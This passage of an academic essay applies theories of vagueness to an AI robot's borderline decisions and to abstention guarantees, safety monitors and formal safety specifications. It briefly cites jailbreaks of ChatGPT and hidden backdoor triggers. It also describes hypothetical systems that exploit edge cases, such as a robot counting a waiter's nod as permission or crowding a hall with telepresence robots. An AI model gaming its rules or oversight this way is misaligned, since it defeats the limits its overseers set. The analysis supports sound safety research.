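Caprice also forbids asking, because asking carries a penalty of 2 on every sharpening, while on each one, either passing or stopping carries none. Williams accepts this kind of result. Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death, and the doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre cheap one, or none. The expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A hedge could be sensible if the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, but if this is indeterminate, Williams's theory forbids the cheap treatment because it is best on neither sharpening.

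That is hard to believe of the robot, since for 2 points it can avoid any risk of losing 10 or 100. But the table may leave something out. If the guests mind a machine settling doubtful cases on its own, the designer can add a penalty of 3 points for doing so. On the first eight cutoffs, stopping then loses 3 points and passing loses 103. On the other three, stopping loses 13 and passing loses 3. Asking still loses 2, so it is now best on all eleven.

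### Choices that follow one another

A rule that permits each of two actions can permit a sequence of choices that nobody should make. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's payment. Accepting is best on the sharpening where Alpha does not survive, so Caprice permits it. But if he accepts, Alpha loses 50 dollars for nothing, whether or not he is Omega.

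Williams prevents this with a record like the one Shapiro uses for conversations. Each action removes the sharpenings on which it was not the best action. If the robot passes through Room A, only the cutoffs from 53 to 55 remain, and it must pass through every room of that size with up to 52 people. If it stops, the cutoffs from 45 to 52 remain, and it must stop at every room of that size with 52 or more. Two robots in the same building could adopt opposite policies after one random choice each, unless they shared a record.

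The philosopher Adam Elga found a further difficulty. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before choosing. Waiting looks obviously right, since Alpha can still do whatever he would have done and keep the dollars. But he knows he will choose at random later, so on the sharpening where he is Omega, waiting is worth 56 and investing now is worth 100. On the other sharpening, waiting is worth −94 and refusing now is worth −90. Waiting is not the best option on either sharpening, so the theory seems to forbid it.

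A theory that forbids waiting would be dangerous in a machine about to do something irreversible. Williams wants the theory to recommend waiting and considers several ways to achieve this. The most ambitious treats an arbitrary choice as making up one's mind, so that the agent forms a belief as well as acting. On each sharpening, we then assume that Alpha will later choose what is best on that sharpening, and waiting is the best option on both.

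The repair does not allow Alpha to let a coin decide, even for a few dollars. Williams accepts that the theory has a "bias to authentic, first-person decision-making". This bias may be reasonable when someone is deciding about their own survival, but a robot that acts for other people should prefer their judgement to its own arbitrary one.

In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory. She denies that any norms of rationality essentially connect different times, and proposes theories of action without such norms. On her general view, the robot's past choice could not by itself make it irrational to stop at the next room. A venue may still want its robots to be consistent, but the reason would be fairness to guests.

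### When permission is indeterminate

Susanna Rinard applies supervaluationism to permission in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function that represents the agent's state of mind, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one. Otherwise, its permissibility is indeterminate. If each cutoff supplies one such function, it is indeterminate both whether the robot may pass through Room A and whether it may stop. Williams complains that this returns the agent to the original problem. Rinard's account accurately describes the robot's position if supervaluationism is right, but it gives the robot no basis for choosing an action.

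Rinard was answering Elga, who argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019), Bradley gives a version of the argument with two bets on a claim about which the agent knows nothing. The first bet loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains 5 for certain. But an agent who always chooses the option with the best worst case will refuse each bet as it is offered, to avoid a possible loss of 10, and so gains nothing. Rinard's theory handles this case well, because refusing both bets is worse than accepting both on every probability function, and is therefore determinately impermissible.

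The best-worst-case rule is also the simplest rule under which the robot asks at Room A, since 2 is less than 10 or 100, so it is worth keeping if possible. Bradley notes that a more sophisticated version handles the two bets correctly. An agent who works backwards from the second choice will foresee taking the second bet after the first, and will accept both.

Bradley's own objection is that Rinard's theory, along with rules from Moss and Rohan Sud, rules out a common form of caution. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the odds of the bets they prefer. No single probability for blue supports both preferences. If it is below a third, red is a better bet than blue, but "not blue" is also a better bet than "not red". Rinard's theory therefore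 makes the cautious pair of preferences determinately impermissible. This is a serious problem for a theory of missing evidence. It is less clearly a problem for a theory of vague words, since the urn contains a definite number of blue marbles, and a supervaluationist denies that any similar hidden fact settles what counts as "crowded".

### What asking achieves

Carlsmith suggests that an AI system unsure about a philosophical question can often just ask people. Whether that helps at Room A depends on what their answer can provide.

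For an epistemicist, an answer is evidence about a hidden fact, and here it would have to be extraordinarily good evidence. Suppose the staff member answers correctly with probability *r*, whether or not the room is crowded, and the robot does as it is told. The expected cost is

2 + (8/11 × 100 + 3/11 × 10) × (1 − *r*).

This is lower than the 2.7 for stopping without a question only if *r* is above 99 per cent. But epistemicists hold that nobody can know whether Room A is crowded, so the robot should save its 2 points and stop. Asking is more promising in a room with 45 people, where the two actions are evenly matched and an informant who is right 61 per cent of the time would be worth consulting. It is also worthwhile when the robot's ignorance comes from its training rather than from the word's vagueness.

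For a supervaluationist, the staff member has no fact to report, so an answer of "crowded" is a new stipulation that rules out the cutoffs from 53 to 55 for the robot's purposes. Its value depends on whether the staff member has the authority to make it. The venue promised its guests not to send the robot through crowded rooms. A staff member who wants the drinks delivered should not be able to weaken that promise by answering "not crowded", so it might be better to ask a guest.

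Asking works best on the contextualist view, because the robot may be missing something that people do know. If the robot thinks that the fire inspector's standard (crowded) and the party host's (not crowded) are equally likely to be in force, passing has an expected loss of 50 and stopping 5, so asking, with a loss of 2, is the best option. Asking still has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability that the inspector's standard applies is between 2 and 80 per cent. The robot should therefore ask "Whose rules are we following?" rather than "Is this room crowded?" If nobody has set a standard, though, the contextualist is in the same position as the supervaluationist, and whoever answers will have to set one.

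### Stipulating a line

Staff could also choose a cutoff in advance. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of the eleven, because each answer can roughly halve the number left. Asking all four loses 8 points, fewer than one needless stop, and the robot would no longer be in doubt about headcounts in rooms of this size. An epistemicist would say that the staff had chosen a policy without discovering what "crowded" means. A contextualist would have them answer the questions again for each purpose.

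MacFarlane argues in *Vagueness as Indecision* that vagueness is indecision about where to draw the line, and that all use of vague words involves something like this choice. He imagines a trainee who sorts apples, sending large ones to a supermarket and the rest to be made into juice. The conveyor belt has a millimetre grid, so the trainee can already see the size of every apple. When the supervisor says "That's a large one" of an apple 84 millimetres across, she gives the trainee no new information about its size. She is proposing a joint plan to count apples of at least 84 millimetres as large, and the trainee agrees by adopting it.

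This describes the robot's training well. The robot could always count the people, and its trainers taught it a way of using "crowded". The theory also makes sense of a question at Room A, as an invitation to settle on a plan together. But a plan cannot be false, so it is unclear what is wrong with calling three people in a large hall a crowd. MacFarlane appeals to practical constraints on plans, and using the word this way would make it hard to coordinate with anyone else. Buchanan, in *Underspecification and Communication*, grants that the theory has many virtues but argues that it fails as an account of communication.

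A designer can also stipulate how borderline cases count without choosing a cutoff. Williams illustrates this with a bowerbird that values a situation by the number of blue things in it. The bird can create either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. Suppose the rule counts an object only if it is true that the object is blue. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects add nothing, and the bird should make the clear one. If instead truth comes in degrees and each object counts by its degree, two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, while the clear one adds 1, so the bird should make the two borderline objects.

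The venue's promise allows the same choice. On a supervaluationist view, passing through Room A costs nothing if the promise is "pay 100 only if it is true that the room was crowded", but is certain to cost 100 if the promise is "pay 100 unless it is true that the room was not crowded". The second wording suits a promise meant to protect people.

The designer could also drop the prices and give the robot only the prohibition. Stopping then keeps the promise on all eleven cutoffs, while passing keeps it on only three. Williams's later paper explains why this should matter even to someone who thinks both actions are permissible. If you have promised to bring something blue and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon. Bringing the fork depends on an arbitrary judgement that could easily have gone the other way, and a good agent avoids relying on such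 judgements when there is an alternative.

### Whether edge cases matter

This effort may be more than the stakes justify. Carlsmith suggests that when it is less clear whether a concept covers a case, the answer often matters less too. His example is a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation. There may be no answer to whether it is alive, and even if it is, the features that make this doubtful may also give it less of what people value in living things.

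Similarly, a room with 52 people is only slightly harder to cross than one with 49, and crowding causes no sudden harm at the cutoff. The cost of 100 starts abruptly there because the venue attached it to the word "crowded". Laws also attach penalties to words, so a company that faces a heavy fine over a doubtful case of consent cannot treat the case as unimportant. Other edge cases are serious in themselves. The choice of treatment matters greatly for a patient on the border between life and death, who is an edge case of "alive".

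The suggestion also assumes that borderline cases turn up no more often than they would by chance. Suppose the robot controls the door of a 100-square-metre hall, earns a point for every guest it admits, and must not let the hall become crowded. If headcounts from 1 to 100 were equally common, one evening in ten would be borderline. But a robot with a learned cutoff of 50 will admit 49 guests whenever it can, so every evening will be borderline. If the designer tells it to keep the hall clearly not crowded, it will stop at 44 every evening, and 44 may itself be a borderline case of "clearly not crowded".

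Carlsmith reports an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that takes this further. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible would drift towards making objects that it counts as paperclips but people do not. Having it ask people first would not solve the problem, because "ask" and "say yes" have edge cases too. The robot at the door, for example, might learn to ask a distracted waiter and count a nod as permission.

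Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only as much pressure as a system actually puts on it, and that a system can use a concept to check its behaviour without trying to maximize anything defined by it. He concedes that a system can still look for the nearest thing its rules do not forbid. The robot at the door does this because it maximizes guests and treats crowding only as a limit. To keep it away from the cutoff, the venue would have to stop rewarding it for each extra guest. If the reward were the same for 30 guests as for 49, the robot would have no reason to look for the cutoff.

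## What a safety guarantee says under each view

The robot at the door fills the hall as far as its rule allows, so the venue may want proof that it will not let in too many people. Suppose the only harm the robot could do is to let the hall become crowded, and engineers prove that it never lets the number of people inside exceed a fixed limit. The venue then advertises that "the system will not cause harm". The three theories disagree about how the proven numerical limit relates to the advertisement's claim, which uses a vague word.

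### Three forms of the guarantee

Take a hall of 100 square metres that fills up to the robot's limit on busy evenings. As before, the hidden cutoff for "crowded" is 50 if there is one, the admissible cutoffs run from 45 to 55, the fire inspector uses 45 and the party host uses 55. The advertisement then has the following status:

| Limit | Epistemicist | Supervaluationist | Contextualist (inspector) | Contextualist (host) |
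|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | true, and people can know it | true | true | true |
| 47 | true, but nobody can know it | neither | false | true |
| 52 | false, but nobody can know it | neither | false | true |
| 60 | false | false | false | false |

For an epistemicist, the advertisement is a claim about a boundary that no one can locate. The engineers cannot write the true cutoff into their specification, so they use a stand-in, say 50, and set the limit at 49. The typical failure is false confidence near the boundary. Suppose the engineers show that the chance of the robot's exceeding 49 is below one in a million. That figure covers only the risk that the robot breaks the stand-in rule. Someone who thinks the eleven cutoffs equally likely should still be only 55 per cent confident that the hall will not become crowded, because five of the eleven are 49 or lower.

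A supervaluationist counts the advertisement as true only if it holds on every admissible sharpening of "harm". Engineers can check the sharpenings one at a time, but they have to check all of them. Suppose a company proves that its chatbot will never cause physical injury or loss of money, and the chatbot then publishes a true but humiliating story about someone. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers emotional harm, so the company had no right to say that the chatbot would cause no harm.

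For a contextualist, the guarantee holds only for a stated context. A limit of 54 keeps the hall uncrowded by the host's standard. If the venue rents out the hall the next day for an event where the inspector's standard applies, the same robot, with the same code and valid proof, will let the hall become crowded by that standard. People may not notice the change, because the wording of the advertisement stays the same. A carefully written certificate would name its standard and lapse when another standard replaced it, and somebody would have to watch for that.

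A venue that cares only about crowding can avoid the dispute by setting its limit at 44, which makes the advertisement true on all three views. This caution does not help if the venue also promises never to turn a guest away when one more person would leave the hall uncrowded. For an epistemicist, exactly one limit, 49, satisfies both promises, but nobody can identify it. For a supervaluationist, each limit from 44 to 54 satisfies both on just one sharpening, so no limit definitely satisfies both. A contextualist would set the limit at 44 for the inspector and 54 for the host. A company that wants its model to refuse every harmful request and grant every harmless one is in the same position as the venue that makes both promises.

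### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The engineers at the venue knew the robot's rule, but when a classifier learns its rule from examples, a guarantee also has to cover inputs that look nothing like those examples. No method can guarantee correct labels for all such inputs, because an adversary who finds one input the classifier gets wrong can submit only that input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a guarantee is possible if the classifier may abstain and can see the new inputs, without labels, before deciding which to answer.

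They call this PQ learning, where P is the source of the training inputs and Q is the source of the new ones. Q can be anything. With high probability, the classifier must satisfy

(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q on which it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The condition limits abstention on P and not on Q because a classifier ought to abstain on everything if Q has nothing in common with P. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

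1. Choose a rule *h* that fits every training label.
2. Look for a rival rule that also fits every training label but disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the remaining new inputs.
3. If there is such a rival, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2. If there is none, stop and use *h* on the inputs that remain.

Each rival removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so the search ends after at most 1/ε rounds. At that point, *h* is wrong about at most a share ε of the remaining inputs. If it were wrong about more, the true rule would itself be a rival of the kind described in step 2, and the search would have continued.

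Suppose the robot has to classify 100 new rooms. Sixty are halls of 100 square metres with at most 40 or at least 60 people, ten are like Room A (52 people in 100 square metres), and thirty are like Room B (30 people in 25 square metres). Its rule *h* is "at least 50 people", and ε is 5 per cent. The rule "at least 0.60 people per square metre" also fits the training labels, but it classifies rooms like A and B differently from *h*. The robot therefore abstains on those 40 rooms and classifies the other 60, on which all the rules agree. If the hundred rooms had included one like Room B and none like Room A, no rival rule would have differed from *h* often enough to make the robot abstain, and it would have misclassified the room like Room B. PQ learning tolerates a few such errors, unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's strict policy.

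The guarantee needs a lot of data, and how much depends on the repertoire's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs on one scale have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff counts 50 people as a crowd but not 60. For such a repertoire, 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 9.4 per cent abstentions on P and 18.7 per cent errors on Q. A million of each lowers these limits to 1.1 and 2.2 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some repertoires no method can do much better.

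Their experiments suggest that simple versions can do well in practice. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested them on a mixture that included either capitals or thousands of slightly altered copies of a few letters the classifier had misclassified. A basic version of their method kept errors and needless abstentions low. SelectiveNet, whose rule for abstaining is set without using the test inputs, did well on the capitals but misclassified all the altered copies. A capital A had a correct label because the researchers stipulated that it belonged with the lower-case *a*.

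The theorem assumes realizability, with the same true rule in training and afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. The guarantee covers a detector of illegal images only as long as the law stays the same after training. It therefore excludes, by assumption, the typical failure under contextualism.

If borderline rooms have no true label, the argument still works for each sharpening separately. If the trainers label only clear cases, any admissible sharpening in the repertoire could serve as the rival in step 2. When the search stops, no such sharpening contradicts the robot's answers on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

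This is weaker than it looks, because different sharpenings may contradict different answers. If *h* has a cutoff of 50, the cutoff of 45 contradicts it on rooms with 45 to 49 people, and the cutoff of 55 contradicts it on rooms with 50 to 54. Each group could make up 5 per cent of the inputs, so up to 10 per cent could get a verdict that is neither true nor false. "Harmful" can be sharpened to an extreme in many more ways than "crowded", so the total could be correspondingly larger.

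Dropping the assumption of a perfect rule also weakens the guarantee. If we know only that some rule in the repertoire is wrong on at most 2 per cent of inputs, both in training and in use, no method can guarantee error and abstention rates that are both below 5 per cent.

### Rejecting a whole set of inputs

A venue might want one decision about a new building instead of one for each room. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner inspects the new inputs as a group and either rejects them all or accepts them all and supplies a rule. If it accepts, the rule must be wrong about at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. The learner must also accept, with high probability, whenever the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

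*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that TDS learning and PQ learning are equivalent if the method has to work for every source of training inputs. This holds even though TDS learning seems a much cruder tool than abstaining case by case, as PQ learning does. The paper shows that an efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, and researchers already knew the reverse.

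Part of the proof resembles a sorites. It starts with a batch of training inputs, which the TDS learner nearly always accepts, and replaces them one at a time with new inputs until the learner often rejects the batch. At least one replacement must have lowered the probability of acceptance, and that replacement provides a weak test for telling a single new input from a training input. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The PQ learner abstains in regions where almost all inputs are new, and uses the TDS learner's rule in regions that the TDS learner accepts. In the remaining regions, new inputs are so rare that the PQ learner can give any answer.

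Because of the equivalence, TDS learning is computationally hard even for linear classifiers, as PQ learning was already known to be. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner query labels before it receives the new inputs. But the learner may query any input, so the trainers must be able to supply a label even for borderline cases.

Neither kind of learner can detect a change of standard. Suppose the robot has learned the host's cutoff of 55 exactly, and the inspector then takes over the same rooms. The inputs have not changed, so a TDS learner must accept them. If all headcounts from 1 to 100 are equally common, the robot will be wrong about 10 per cent of the rooms, those with 45 to 54 people. The guarantee fails because the labels no longer come from the same rule.

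### Stopping when rival policies disagree

A robot moving through a building makes one decision after another, and a single mistake can put it in situations its training didn't cover. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron to sequential decisions like these. Their learner is given recordings of an expert in two environments. The recordings from the training environment show the situations the expert met and what the expert did. Those from the test environment show only the situations, as in dashcam footage that does not show how the driver steered.

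Their method is called SeqRejectron. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the method has four steps:

1. Keep every policy in the repertoire that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of these as the base policy.
3. Use the test recordings to choose a small set of validators from the policies kept in step 1. For each of those policies, the validators should only rarely object to the base policy later than that policy would have done.
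4. Follow the base policy, and stop at the first situation in which any validator would act differently.

The number of validators needed depends on how much error the designer will tolerate, not on the length of the task or the size of the repertoire. If the tolerance in step 3 is 10 per cent and the overall confidence is 95 per cent, 140 validators are enough.

The resulting robot must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that it stop in at most a fraction ε of runs in the training environment. Soundness requires that, in the test environment, its average cost before stopping exceed the expert's cost over the same stretch by at most ε. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a robot can satisfy soundness by never moving and completeness by never stopping. The method achieves soundness because the expert's policy is among those kept in step 1. The validators therefore seldom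 stop the robot too late, and until they do, it acts as the expert would have.

Suppose a waiter taught a robot to deliver drinks but never took it through a crowded room. The robot's base policy counts people, and one of its validators measures density. The two agree in the corridors and the large halls. The base policy would enter Room B, but the validator would reject this, so the robot stops at the door.

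A robot that stops in a doorway and blocks the exit still satisfies soundness, because the condition does not cover what happens after the robot stops. Goel, Pei and Wang also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and cost is counted over the whole run, but they assume that the expert is always available and that the handover adds no cost. They acknowledge that the method needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist, and that a robot in a very different environment may stop on nearly every run.

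In their experiments, an expert took over at each stop, and the method recovered between half and nearly all of the performance that the base policy lost in a new environment. When they made a simulated pendulum 40 per cent heavier, the method recovered 99.8 per cent and stopped in 2.4 per cent of training episodes. When they cut a walking robot's motor torque to 40 per cent, it recovered 51 per cent. Validators that were just retrained copies of the robot's base policy recovered only 16 per cent, and in one setting of the game Freeway such copies never triggered a stop. This is good evidence that omitting a sharpening is dangerous in practice, since similar copies tend to omit the same ones.

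The expert's action replaces the true label here, so the guarantee depends less on any theory of vagueness. The waiter either enters Room A or does not, whether or not there is a fact about whether the room is crowded. The designer is guaranteed that the robot will behave like the waiter, which is only as good as the waiter's judgement.

People waver over borderline cases, so a real waiter might enter Room A on some days and not on others. For such experts, the method adds up small differences between policies. It measures the difference between two policies in a given situation by

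1 − Σ √(*p*(*a*) *q*(*a*)),

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the probabilities they give to action *a*, and it stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget. If the base policy enters rooms like Room A with probability 0.6 and a validator does so with probability 0.4, each such room adds about 0.02. With a budget of 0.1, the robot deals with four of them and stops at the fifth. This treats vagueness better than a rule that stops at the first disagreement, but it requires more demonstrations for the same accuracy.

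Goel, Pei and Wang also allow the expert's policy to lie outside the repertoire, and allow the two environments to have different experts. The guarantee then weakens as the mismatch grows. For example, a waiter who works to the host's standard might make the training recordings, and one who works to the inspector's standard might make the test recordings. The robot cannot measure their disagreement directly, because the test recordings contain no actions.

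### Mistakes and needless abstentions

A platform's filter has to judge each post as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this as a series of *T* rounds. In each round, the learner receives either an ordinary input, drawn at random from a fixed source, or one inserted by an adversary, without being told which. It answers or abstains, and then sees the true label. Every mistake counts against it, and so does every abstention on an ordinary input, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

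*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a learner that knows how ordinary inputs are distributed. Over a million rounds with a repertoire of VC dimension 1, the method makes at most 48 mistakes and on average at most two needless abstentions, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

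Without that knowledge, the learner can do much worse, even with a simple repertoire. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for some repertoires of VC dimension 1, the learner must make on the order of √*T* mistakes and needless abstentions combined. Their example is a tree with a secret path from the root, where a point's true label is "yes" if it is on the path and "no" otherwise.

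Suppose 10,000 rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100, and every point on the path has 100 branches. In each block, the learner sees random branches from one point on the path, and only one of the 100 branches continues the path. The adversary has picked one block at random to be the ordinary data and inserted the other 99, but the learner cannot tell which is which. Each abstention therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of being needless. If the learner answers, its best guess is "no", and until it has seen the right branch, that guess is wrong 1 time in 100. Either way, the expected total of needless abstentions and wrong answers over 10,000 rounds is of the order of 100. The tree is artificial, and the proof does not show that cutoffs for "crowded" behave as badly.

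Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that both kinds of error can still grow more slowly than *T* for every repertoire of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off. For VC dimension *d* and any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order *T*<sup>α</sup> and its needless abstentions to order *dT*<sup>1−α</sup>, and for some repertoires no learner can beat this. For a million rounds and *d* = 1, leaving out constant factors, a designer can choose among combinations such as these:

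| α | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 |

All these results assume realizability, even for the inserted inputs. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues that fits this assumption, a computer guesses which branch a program will take before evaluating the condition. Evaluating the condition then reveals the right answer, but no comparable step reveals whether 52 people are a crowd.

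The way the model counts abstentions also conflicts with strict supervaluationism. Suppose all the rooms are ordinary and one in ten is borderline. Under strict supervaluationism, a robot that abstained in exactly the borderline rooms would be faultless, but in the model its 100,000 abstentions over a million rounds would all count as needless. The robot would have to answer in nearly all the borderline rooms to achieve any of the combinations in the table.

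Goel, Hanneke and colleagues point out that the adversary need not commit to one rule in advance. It can choose labels as it goes, provided that at every stage some rule in the repertoire fits all the labels so far, and their method for a known distribution still works in that case. Staff who settle borderline rooms one at a time, and respect the penumbral connections, produce labels of this kind. The bound can then be given a weaker reading, as a limit on how often the robot fails to anticipate the staff's decisions. A supervaluationist can accept this reading without believing in a hidden cutoff.

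### Labels that follow no rule

In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) drops the assumption that the labels follow a rule. The adversary may attach any label to any input, even an ordinary one. No learner can then avoid mistakes, so Montasser compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in the repertoire, chosen with hindsight. For many repertoires, including linear classifiers and some neural networks, the learner can keep its excess mistakes and its needless abstentions each to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* rounds, apart from factors that depend on the repertoire. Without those factors, that is about 10,000 of each in a million rounds.

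The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules, one stricter than the other. A bracket gives an answer only where its two rules agree. For example, a bracket with cutoffs of 45 and 55 answers "not crowded" up to 44 people and "crowded" from 55, and abstains in between. The learner keeps many brackets, picks one at random in each round, and lowers the weight of those that would have answered wrongly.

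A bracket's two rules resemble a supervaluationist's pair of extreme sharpenings only at first, because Montasser's learner regularly replaces its brackets with narrower ones whose two rules agree on every input it has already received. Once it has received a room with 50 people as input, every new bracket gives an answer for 50. It abstains because an input is unfamiliar, so it stops abstaining once the input is familiar, even if the case is still borderline.

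This guarantee still holds if borderline inputs have no true label, because it requires only a recorded label. It is also weaker, because when labellers disagree, even the best rule fails to match many of the labels, and the learner may do slightly worse than that rule. Each label must still be either "crowded" or "not crowded", so labellers cannot record an input as "borderline".

### The dispute over formal specifications

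Dalrymple (davidad), who thinks that language models have begun to grasp what goodness is, has also argued for guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers supply a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

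They argue mainly that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a model's safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also give a model a hidden flaw that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

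Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is hard to formalize. They suggest defining it separately for each context, using several specifications at once, or using a probability distribution over specifications. These suggestions closely match the three theories, and they can give different results. Suppose a verifier proves that the hall never holds more than 47 people. If the eleven cutoffs have equal weight in a distribution, this limit is safe with probability 8/11, or 73 per cent. If the specification is the whole set of cutoffs, the limit fails because it breaks three of them. If the specification depends on context, the limit passes for the host and fails for the inspector. Their definition of guaranteed safety allows a single specification, a set or a distribution, so a certificate needs to state which one was used and why.

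Armstrong raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that a proof relates formal objects to one another, so its rigour matters only as long as those objects correspond to the things people care about. He thinks the most formal plans for making AI safe are often the sloppiest, because they either assume that someone has defined the important concepts or leave those concepts out. Like Yudkowsky, he expects an optimizing system to seek out edge cases.

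Suppose the robot at the door earns a point for everyone who takes part in an event, and engineers have proved that it will never admit more than 44 people. It admits 44 people and then fills the rest of the floor with telepresence robots until nobody can reach the exit. The proof is still correct because "people" in the specification means human bodies. The engineers could have added a definition that counts telepresence robots, but only if they had thought of them.

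This objection is strongest where a word has open texture, because nobody can list sharpenings that depend on things not yet invented. It is weaker against a cautious limit on a familiar scale, such as 44 people in a hall used only by people. The objection also applies to testing, because testers need some idea of harm to recognize a failure. It therefore gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues can fairly reply that a written specification at least gives critics something definite to challenge.

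As an alternative, Armstrong (2026) proposes in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that a small research team work directly on value generalization, the ability to carry values into situations that their original definitions did not cover. A reply in the discussion of *Value Generalisation 2* suggests that researchers could partly prove that an AI system generalizes human values at least as well as any person would. Such a proof would need a formal standard of good generalization, and people who disagree about Room C do not share one.

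The largest attempt to put Dalrymple's programme into practice has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its original plan in early 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the abilities it needed. Since May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has concentrated on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

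ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to any difficulty in defining harm. Still, the new focus suits formal methods better. Engineers can define a machine's states exactly, so there are no borderline cases of a program writing outside its allotted memory, though harm is as vague as before.

A developer can respect Armstrong's point and still use proofs by separating two claims. The venue could publish a proof that the hall never holds more than 44 human bodies. It could then argue informally that 44 bodies in 100 square metres are not a crowd by the inspector's standard if nothing else takes up floor space. A computer can check the proof once and for all, but people would have to reconsider the argument whenever the inspector's standard changed or something new entered the hall.
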